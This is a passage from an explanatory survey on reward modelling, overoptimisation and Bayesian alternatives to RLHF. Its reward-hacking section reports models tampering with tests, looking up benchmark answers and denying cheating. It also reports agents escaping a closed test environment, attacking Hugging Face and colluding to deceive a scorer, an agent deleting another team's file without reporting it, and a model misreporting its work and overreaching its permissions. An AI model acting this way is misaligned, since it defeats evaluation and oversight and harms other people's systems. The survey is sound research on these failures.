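How far a developer can safely optimise should also depend on how many comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the relationship for a simplified case, in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting model can't exceed

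$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$ and a million at most $5.4\sigma$, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the ceiling by only 38%. The formula also suggests a budget for optimisation. $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because beyond that point the extra optimisation has no information about people to draw on. They tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

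Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the new model's answers and refit the reward model during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds raises the gold score by $b\,d \log k$. In the egg example, raters would see the ten pages in the second round and mark them down.

### Raters who are misled or flattered

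The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, but human raters can make mistakes, and a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce those mistakes. Gao and colleagues name this as the main thing their experiment leaves out. They mention a 2017 case in which a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the raters were judging a video and couldn't tell the difference.

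The best-known case in a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it praised and agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI said the changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

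The same formula shows how this can happen without any error in fitting. Suppose a user shows the assistant a weak business plan. Honest criticism is worth 1 to them and praise is worth 0, but praise is pleasant to read, which adds 1.5 to its appeal when they rate it. Users then prefer the praise 62% of the time. The reward model fits this rate correctly by scoring praise 0.5 higher than criticism, and more ratings only make that estimate more precise. A full Bayesian posterior with the same human model would concentrate on the same false estimate, as happened with the machine watching the commuter.

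Raters also disagree with each other. In figures that Korbak and colleagues collected from three well-known RLHF projects, two raters agreed on 68% or 72% of comparisons, and raters agreed with the researchers on 63% or 77%. If 72% of raters prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.94 higher, as if everyone had the same mild preference and sometimes made mistakes. But the other 28% may want something different. The raters in these projects came only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia, so the reward also reflects whom the developers hired.

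### Cheating on automatic tests

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The reward is a written rule, as in the CoastRunners boat race. No one compares answers, and the process doesn't infer what people value. A model can earn the reward by writing good code, but also by altering the tests or writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this kind of reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

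Models cheat often enough to interfere with measurements of what they can do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists other cases from the same year. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks, using elaborate methods to get at the grading rubric. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked up the answers online and decoded them.

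The most serious incident of this kind also happened in July. OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in a closed environment with no internet access. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

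In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the results, including several that Faisal reports, were:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
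| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real and appear even between models from the same developer, so cheating isn't an inevitable result of training models this way. Still, a low rate on 25 scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a situation like ExploitGym.

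Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking also covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did what the instruction said but ignored what the people who gave it would obviously have wanted. The failure did not come from a faulty automatic test.

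Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looks at less obvious shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out an answer from a file's metadata. Thaman tested 13 leading models, and at least one never took these shortcuts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 328 as sycophancy and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified these reports, and users notice sycophancy more easily than a doctored test, so the counts are weak evidence of how common either one is.

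OpenAI gave other reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model didn't follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model had also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

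### Treating a written reward as evidence

A written reward doesn't have to be the last word on what its author wants. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat it as evidence about the reward the designer had in mind. Designers write a reward function while thinking of particular situations, and they choose one that would produce good behaviour there. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^*$ the intended one and $E$ the environment the designer was thinking of, the likelihood is

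$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, E) \propto e^{\beta V(\tilde r,\, r^*,\, E)}$$

where $V$ is the amount of intended reward a robot would collect in $E$ by maximising the written reward. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the designer choosing between reward functions instead of drinks.

Suppose a designer tests a robot vacuum in flats that have rugs but no jigsaw puzzles on the floor, and writes a reward of 1 point for every patch of floor it cleans, whatever is lying there. Cleaning the rugs is worth 2 if people want that and $-2$ if they don't. The designer could instead have excluded rugs from the reward, which would be worth 0 either way. With $\beta$ at 1, a designer who wanted clean rugs would include them with probability 0.88, and one who didn't would include them with probability 0.12. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability that the robot should clean rugs is now 0.88.

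A reward that excluded jigsaws would have produced the same behaviour in the test flats, so the designer's failure to mention them is no evidence about whether the robot may vacuum over one. The robot's probability that it may therefore stays at its prior. If it thinks vacuuming over a jigsaw is equally likely to be worth 1 or $-20$, the expected reward is $-9.5$ and it should go round. A robot that took the written reward literally would vacuum over the jigsaw and earn a point for each patch.

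Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where the designer had thought about grass and paths but not about lava, which appeared only later. Robots that followed the written reward walked through the lava when that was shorter, while robots that inferred what reward the designer might have intended, and planned cautiously across the possibilities, mostly avoided it. But this caution also makes a robot avoid new things that are harmless or useful. The inference also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider how it would have behaved under every other reward the designer might have written.

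The method protects a robot in situations that its designer didn't foresee, but it can fail when the environment the designer had in mind already contains the loophole. In CoastRunners, the designers chose the reward for a course on which circling and hitting the same blocks scored best. The formula assumes that they chose a reward whose results they would like on that course, so it would treat the circling as evidence that they wanted it. The same problem arises in a coding task whose tests the model can edit. Avoiding it would require a likelihood that describes a designer who imagined only ordinary ways of racing or programming, and someone would have to specify what those are.

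### Which failures could a Bayesian treatment fix?

Errors in the reward model are the most promising case, because many come from a lack of data, which a posterior can represent. The comparisons of short answers about eggs fit two hypotheses equally well. Either longer answers are always better, and the ten-page answer is worth 3, or they are better only up to a point, and the ten-page answer is worth $-1$. A reward model that gives both hypotheses equal probability gives the ten-page answer an average score of 1. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the trained model would write it 3% of the time instead of 59%, and the average true worth of its answers would be 0.71 instead of $-0.28$.

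The result depends on how the averaging is done, though. Hahami and colleagues show that adding uncertainty about the reward to Korbak and colleagues' inference over answers gives an uncertain answer a score above its average reward. For the ten pages, the score would be 2.65, because the formula averages $e^{r/\tau}$ and so gives the high-reward hypothesis the most influence. Their cautious alternative gives $-0.65$. Doubt about values therefore helps only if the hypotheses include the right one and designers decide what the model should do with the doubt.

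Misled and flattered raters are harder to deal with, because the error is in the model of how people give ratings. A Bayesian could add flattery to the likelihood, much as Evans and colleagues added temptation. But ratings, like other behaviour, can't separate people's biases from their values. Separating them requires other evidence, such as what users think of an AI's advice a month later, and an assumption about which of their judgments should count.

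Better inference from human ratings doesn't help when a model cheats on an automatic test, because there were no ratings. Inverse reward design, a Bayesian approach, treats the test as evidence of what its author wanted. But a model may already have correctly inferred that nobody wanted it to edit the tests. If training keeps rewarding any output that passes, an accurate posterior over the test author's intentions won't stop the model from cheating. Developers have to reward the model for acting on those intentions or keep the tests where it can't access them.

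## Bayesian methods tried on language models

The ten pages about eggs scored highly because an ordinary reward model cannot record how little evidence supports a score. Researchers have built reward models that do record this and tested whether they reduce overoptimisation. Others have adapted ideas from IRL and active learning, inferring rewards from text that people wrote or asking users well-chosen questions. Most experiments used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and another AI model usually took the place of human judges.

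### Measuring a reward model's uncertainty

One way to find out where a reward model is unreliable is to train several and see where they disagree. The members of such an *ensemble* learn from the same comparisons but start from different random settings, so they tend to agree about familiar kinds of answer and differ about unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three rules for turning several scores into one. With these invented scores, the rules disagree about the ten pages:

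| Answer | Scores from three reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ten pages about eggs | 4, 3, −1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The average still favours the ten pages, but the two cautious rules favour the clear instructions. According to Hahami and colleagues, the 2024 experiments showed that the cautious rules reduce reward hacking.

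An ensemble can detect only the errors that its members don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that language models still exploited misleading features that all the reward models rewarded. If all three models had learned that longer is better, they might score the ten pages 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and every rule in the table would give about 3. Shared errors are likely because the models learn from the same data. A true posterior would also include the reward functions that fit the data but are not in the ensemble.

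A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one network. A reward model's earlier layers turn an answer into a list of numbers $h$, called features, and its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The Bayesian version leaves the earlier layers fixed and keeps a Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights. If the weights have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the reward has mean $m^\top h$ and variance $h^\top \Sigma h$.

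Suppose the only features are clarity and length, and their weights have independent standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. If both features of an answer equal 1, its reward variance is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. If its length were 10 instead, the variance would be $0.01 + 4 = 4.01$. The uncertainty therefore grows automatically for answers with extreme feature values. But if the network maps a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one to the same features, the last layer assigns both the same estimated reward and the same uncertainty.

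Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the features as well as the weights. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) describes each answer by 1,024 factors and computes

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is present in the answer, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Neither can be negative, and the prior favours values near zero, so the model should rely on a few factors that explain many comparisons. Duan and colleagues fitted both sets of numbers by variational inference. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this increased training time only from 11.70 to 11.86 hours.

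The first tests used 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons. On new comparisons from the same source, a standard model picked the preferred answer 68.8% of the time, the average of three standard models 69.9%, and BNRM 74.2%. On RewardBench, a separate collection of test comparisons, the figures were 64.5%, 65.2% and 72.5%. The gain was much smaller for a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, which improved from 93.1% to 93.6%. With a newer 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 comparisons, BNRM scored 79.5% on RewardBench, below the 80.7% scored by InfoRM, a method that limits how much information the reward model can use.

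A reward model can judge ordinary comparisons well and still fail under optimisation, so Duan and colleagues also looked for signs of reward hacking. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for BNRM. When they used each model to pick the best of up to 405 answers, scores from a separate gold reward model showed overoptimisation only with the standard model.

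They then used BNRM to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. On a set of difficult questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer 50% of the time and the original model's 22% of the time. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained model's 51% of the time and the original's 31% of the time. The training clearly helped, but these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian reward model, because they didn't include a model trained with an ordinary reward model. On eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama's average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, with about two thirds of the gain coming from one trivia test. A second model's average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%.

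BNRM doesn't lower scores that are uncertain, so its benefits probably come mainly from a prior that discourages reliance on many weak clues. Its factors are also easier to inspect than ordinary features, though what they show isn't entirely reassuring. GPT-5 described one of the 20 most heavily weighted factors as misplaced refusals and low-quality replies, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because no weight can be negative, this factor can only increase an answer's reward.

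### How the same uncertainty can raise or lower a score

The two ways of scoring an uncertain answer that Hahami and colleagues derived, one optimistic and one pessimistic, use the same probabilities.

The optimistic score builds on the Bayesian reading of RLHF, in which $e^{r/\tau}$ is the likelihood and $\tau$ the weight of the KL penalty. If the reward is uncertain, a Bayesian averages this likelihood over the reward's possible values. The score $\tilde r$ that has the same effect as the average satisfies

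$$e^{\tilde r/\tau} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\tau}\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde r_{\text{optimistic}} = \tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]$$

If the reward's distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\tau$.

For the pessimistic score, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$. The adversary wants the result to be as low as possible but pays a penalty for moving away from $p$:

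$$\tilde r_{\text{pessimistic}} = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\right\} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

With a normal distribution, the adversary does best by shifting the whole curve down by some distance $\delta$. The shifted curve has a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ from the original, so the result is $\mu - \delta + \tau\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. This is lowest when $\delta = \sigma^2/\tau$, which gives $\mu - \sigma^2/2\tau$.

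With $\tau$ at 0.5, the optimistic score is the mean plus the variance and the pessimistic score is the mean minus the variance:

| Answer | Mean reward | Variance | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Well supported | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, training on the optimistic scores makes the uncertain answer about 8,000 times as likely as the other. Training on the pessimistic scores makes it about 1/150 as likely, and training on the means would make it 7 times as likely.

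Both scores use the same posterior, so the caution comes from the decision rule, not from Bayes' theorem. The optimistic rule can be useful when someone will check the results, for example when a writer wants unusual ideas and can discard the bad ones. It is dangerous in RLHF because training pushes the model toward answers whose scores are too high.

The pessimistic formula also connects the three ensemble rules. It approaches the average when $\tau$ is very large and the lowest score when $\tau$ is close to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it becomes the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, with a multiple of $1/(2\tau)$. Developers could therefore use the KL penalty to set the level of caution instead of tuning the multiple separately. However, Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that limiting change to the language model and guarding against errors in the reward are different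 aims, which may need different settings.

In practice, an ensemble has too few members to estimate the variance well. With five reward models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The bell-curve formula can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 3 and the other two score it −1. With $\tau$ at 0.25, the exact pessimistic score is −0.6, but the formula gives −3.5, which is lower than any model's score. Ordinary comparison data also don't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones, which makes the uncertainty harder to calibrate. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how confident each judgment was. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it contains no evidence that their choice of multiple works better than tuning it.

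### Cautious training and cautious selection

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of cautious methods. They use the same kind of gold-model experiment as Gao and colleagues to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with several cautious methods, including one of their own.

Their method, SignCert-PO, doesn't use a posterior. In the training algorithm they used, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ono and colleagues argue that reward errors often do harm by giving an advantage the wrong sign. They therefore calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last-layer weights that would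 flip the sign:

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage, $h$ its features and $\bar h$ the group's average features. They then multiply the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$, where $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose two answers each score 0.6 above average. The first answer's features are at a distance of 1 from the group's average and the second's are at a distance of 6, so $\Delta$ is 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If $\epsilon$ is 0.15, the first answer's advantage is multiplied by 0.75 and the second's by −0.5. Training therefore makes the second answer less likely, even though it scored above average, because a small error in the reward model could account for its advantage.

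The table shows how often the gold model preferred each trained model's output to a human-written reference. The ensemble averaged the rewards from three reward models and subtracted a multiple of their variance. AdvPO, an earlier method, measures uncertainty from last-layer features and trains on a pessimistic reward, so it is the closest of these methods to a Bayesian last layer.

| Task and language model | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
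|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

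The ensemble did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on all four summary tasks. Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models to keep the ensemble's total size comparable, and these may have been less accurate. However, larger reward models didn't help when they tried them with Pythia 1B. On the instruction tasks, ordinary training made the language models worse than they were at the start. The ensemble prevented most or all of this damage but brought little or no improvement over the starting point.

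SignCert-PO had the highest score in five of the six rows. Another method, BSPO, scored highest on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 78.3%. Some of the results for the other methods come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model's judgments to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a very small penalty, the gold score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training.

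Developers can also be cautious when choosing between finished answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and counted how often the selected answer was correct. In each cell below, the first figure is the best accuracy at any number of answers and the second is the accuracy with 512:

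| Test | Reward only | Reward minus error | Error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Subtracting the error greatly reduced overoptimisation on school maths, the only subject the second network was trained on. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This suggests caution helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a bad reward model.

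The prediction error measures how unusual an answer is, not how likely its reward is to be wrong. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a long wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty was subtracted. The same penalty would lower the score of a correct answer that used an original method. The second network also has to be imperfect. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers better.

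### Learning from text that people wrote

Developers could use inverse reinforcement learning to learn from what people write when they do a task themselves, instead of from comparisons. Recent versions train a *discriminator*, a network that estimates whether a demonstrator or the language model wrote a text. They reward the language model for writing text that looks like the demonstrations.

If demonstrators would produce a text with probability $\rho$ and the language model with probability $\pi$, the best possible discriminator outputs

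$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

This is Bayes' theorem with even prior odds, but the hypotheses are about who wrote the text, not what people value, and the resulting reward is a single estimate without a posterior.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined a discriminator with automatic tests. The reward is the discriminator's output, $D$, if an answer passes the tests and zero otherwise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 buggy programs that people had fixed. Its success rate rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as that of a model trained on tests alone, but its fixes were small, like the human ones. The model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to.

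The story experiment used 25,000 examples from Reddit and an AI judge in place of an automatic test. The share of the model's stories that a second judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the first judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher share, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

A third experiment tested for reward hacking. A 3-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that checked its answers. When Damani and colleagues trained it to imitate demonstrations and then rewarded it for passing the check, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

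The formula for $D$ helps explain this result. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in 10% of them. If the model being trained cheats 96% of the time, the best discriminator gives cheating a score of $0.10/(0.10+0.96) \approx 0.09$ and honest work $0.90/(0.90+0.04) \approx 0.96$. Cheating then earns much less reward, so the model does it less often. The method needs demonstrators who rarely cheat and a discriminator that keeps learning as the model changes.

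In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used a discriminator without any automatic test. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations, although the title refers to humans. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight features covering its topics, its length, and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. This makes the learned reward easy to inspect.

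In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Leaving out ties, plain imitation won 79.0% of the comparisons, and imitation followed by PARED won 85.8%. The closest competitor, at 82.0%, was imitation followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. With another model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, less than the 75.9% won by simply maximising the ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

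Wiliński and colleagues also showed why the reward needs to keep changing. When they trained the discriminator once and then froze it, the language model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480, because the reward put a large positive weight on length, which they found by inspecting it. The discriminator then rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own in about 92% of pairs, but the model's win rate was only 58.1%. Retraining the discriminator on the model's latest answers kept the average length near 648 tokens.

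*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a reward model trained by IRL on demonstrations was more accurate on RewardBench comparisons than the imitation-trained model it started from.

Human-written text is plentiful, and it shows what people write when no AI has suggested an answer. But it also contains their mistakes and habits. If most people who explain a medicine's side effects leave out a rare but dangerous one, a discriminator will favour explanations that leave it out too. Readers comparing two explanations might notice that only one mentions it.

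### Inferring one user's preferences in conversation

A standard reward model combines the judgments of many raters, so it can't predict what a particular user wants when people disagree. An assistant could ask the user, but a user will answer only a few questions.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of learning a user's preferences between a language model and a Bayesian program. The language model identifies features that might matter to the user. The Bayesian program keeps a probability distribution over how much the user cares about each feature and picks the comparison with the greatest expected information gain. The language model then turns that comparison into an ordinary question, and the program uses the answer to update the probabilities.

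Suppose someone looking for a restaurant cares mainly about price, distance, quiet or food, and each is equally likely. Asking whether price matters most gets a yes a quarter of the time and provides 0.81 bits of information on average, where one bit halves the possibilities. Asking whether they would prefer a cheap place nearby or a quiet one with excellent food provides a full bit. A second question that pairs the features differently then identifies the one that matters most, if the person answers without mistakes.

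In user studies, this system learned people's preferences better than earlier methods that used only a language model or only Bayesian question selection. The combination makes sense because language models are good at suggesting what might matter, and the Bayesian program tracks what the user's answers have and haven't settled. But if the language model never suggests wheelchair access as a feature, the program can't learn that the user needs it.

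In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do Bayesian updating themselves. In their main task, a user chooses between flights over several rounds, and the assistant has to predict the next choice. The language models they tested improved less than they should have as they saw more choices. The researchers therefore wrote a Bayesian program that keeps a posterior over the user's preferences, and trained language models to imitate its predictions.

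Training the language models on the Bayesian program's predictions worked better than training them on users' actual choices, even though the program is sometimes wrong. To see why, suppose that after one round there is a 73% chance that a user prefers cheap flights and a 27% chance that they prefer short ones. The program always predicts the cheap flight at this stage, so the training examples clearly link the evidence to the prediction. If the model instead trains on what users choose next, the right answer is the short flight about a quarter of the time, and nothing in the conversation explains why.

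The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and web shop products, which suggests that they had learned something more general than facts about flights. But the users in the training data were simulated and had fixed preferences, unlike someone who changes their mind after seeing the prices. A model that imitates a Bayesian program's predictions also doesn't necessarily hold an explicit posterior that anyone can inspect.

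### Which comparisons with RLHF are missing

Ono and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like test of caution within RLHF, because the methods they compared started from the same models and used the same preference data. Duan and colleagues' accuracy tests are also like for like, but they test the reward models rather than the assistants trained with them. Yu and colleagues kept the language model and reward model the same, but only selected between answers, without further training.

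The evidence on learning from demonstrations doesn't include a fair comparison with RLHF. Damani and colleagues compared their method with training on automatic tests or an AI judge. Wiliński and colleagues' DPO baseline did use comparisons, but they labelled the expert's answer as better than the model's without having anyone judge the two. A fair test would give two teams the same budget for human work, have one collect demonstrations and the other comparisons, and ask new people to judge the resulting assistants.

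The two conversational methods solve a different problem from RLHF, and neither study compares its method with a full RLHF assistant. A useful baseline would be a current assistant told to ask about the user's preferences and allowed the same number of questions. The test should also include people who contradict themselves, because a simulated user with fixed preferences makes Bayesian updating look easier than it is.

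None of the tests of uncertain reward models deals with raters who prefer flattery. Researchers could give simulated raters a known bias toward flattery and check whether a Bayesian reward model that allows for such a bias recovers what the raters would want without it. They would then have to repeat the test with a bias that the model's designers hadn't anticipated.
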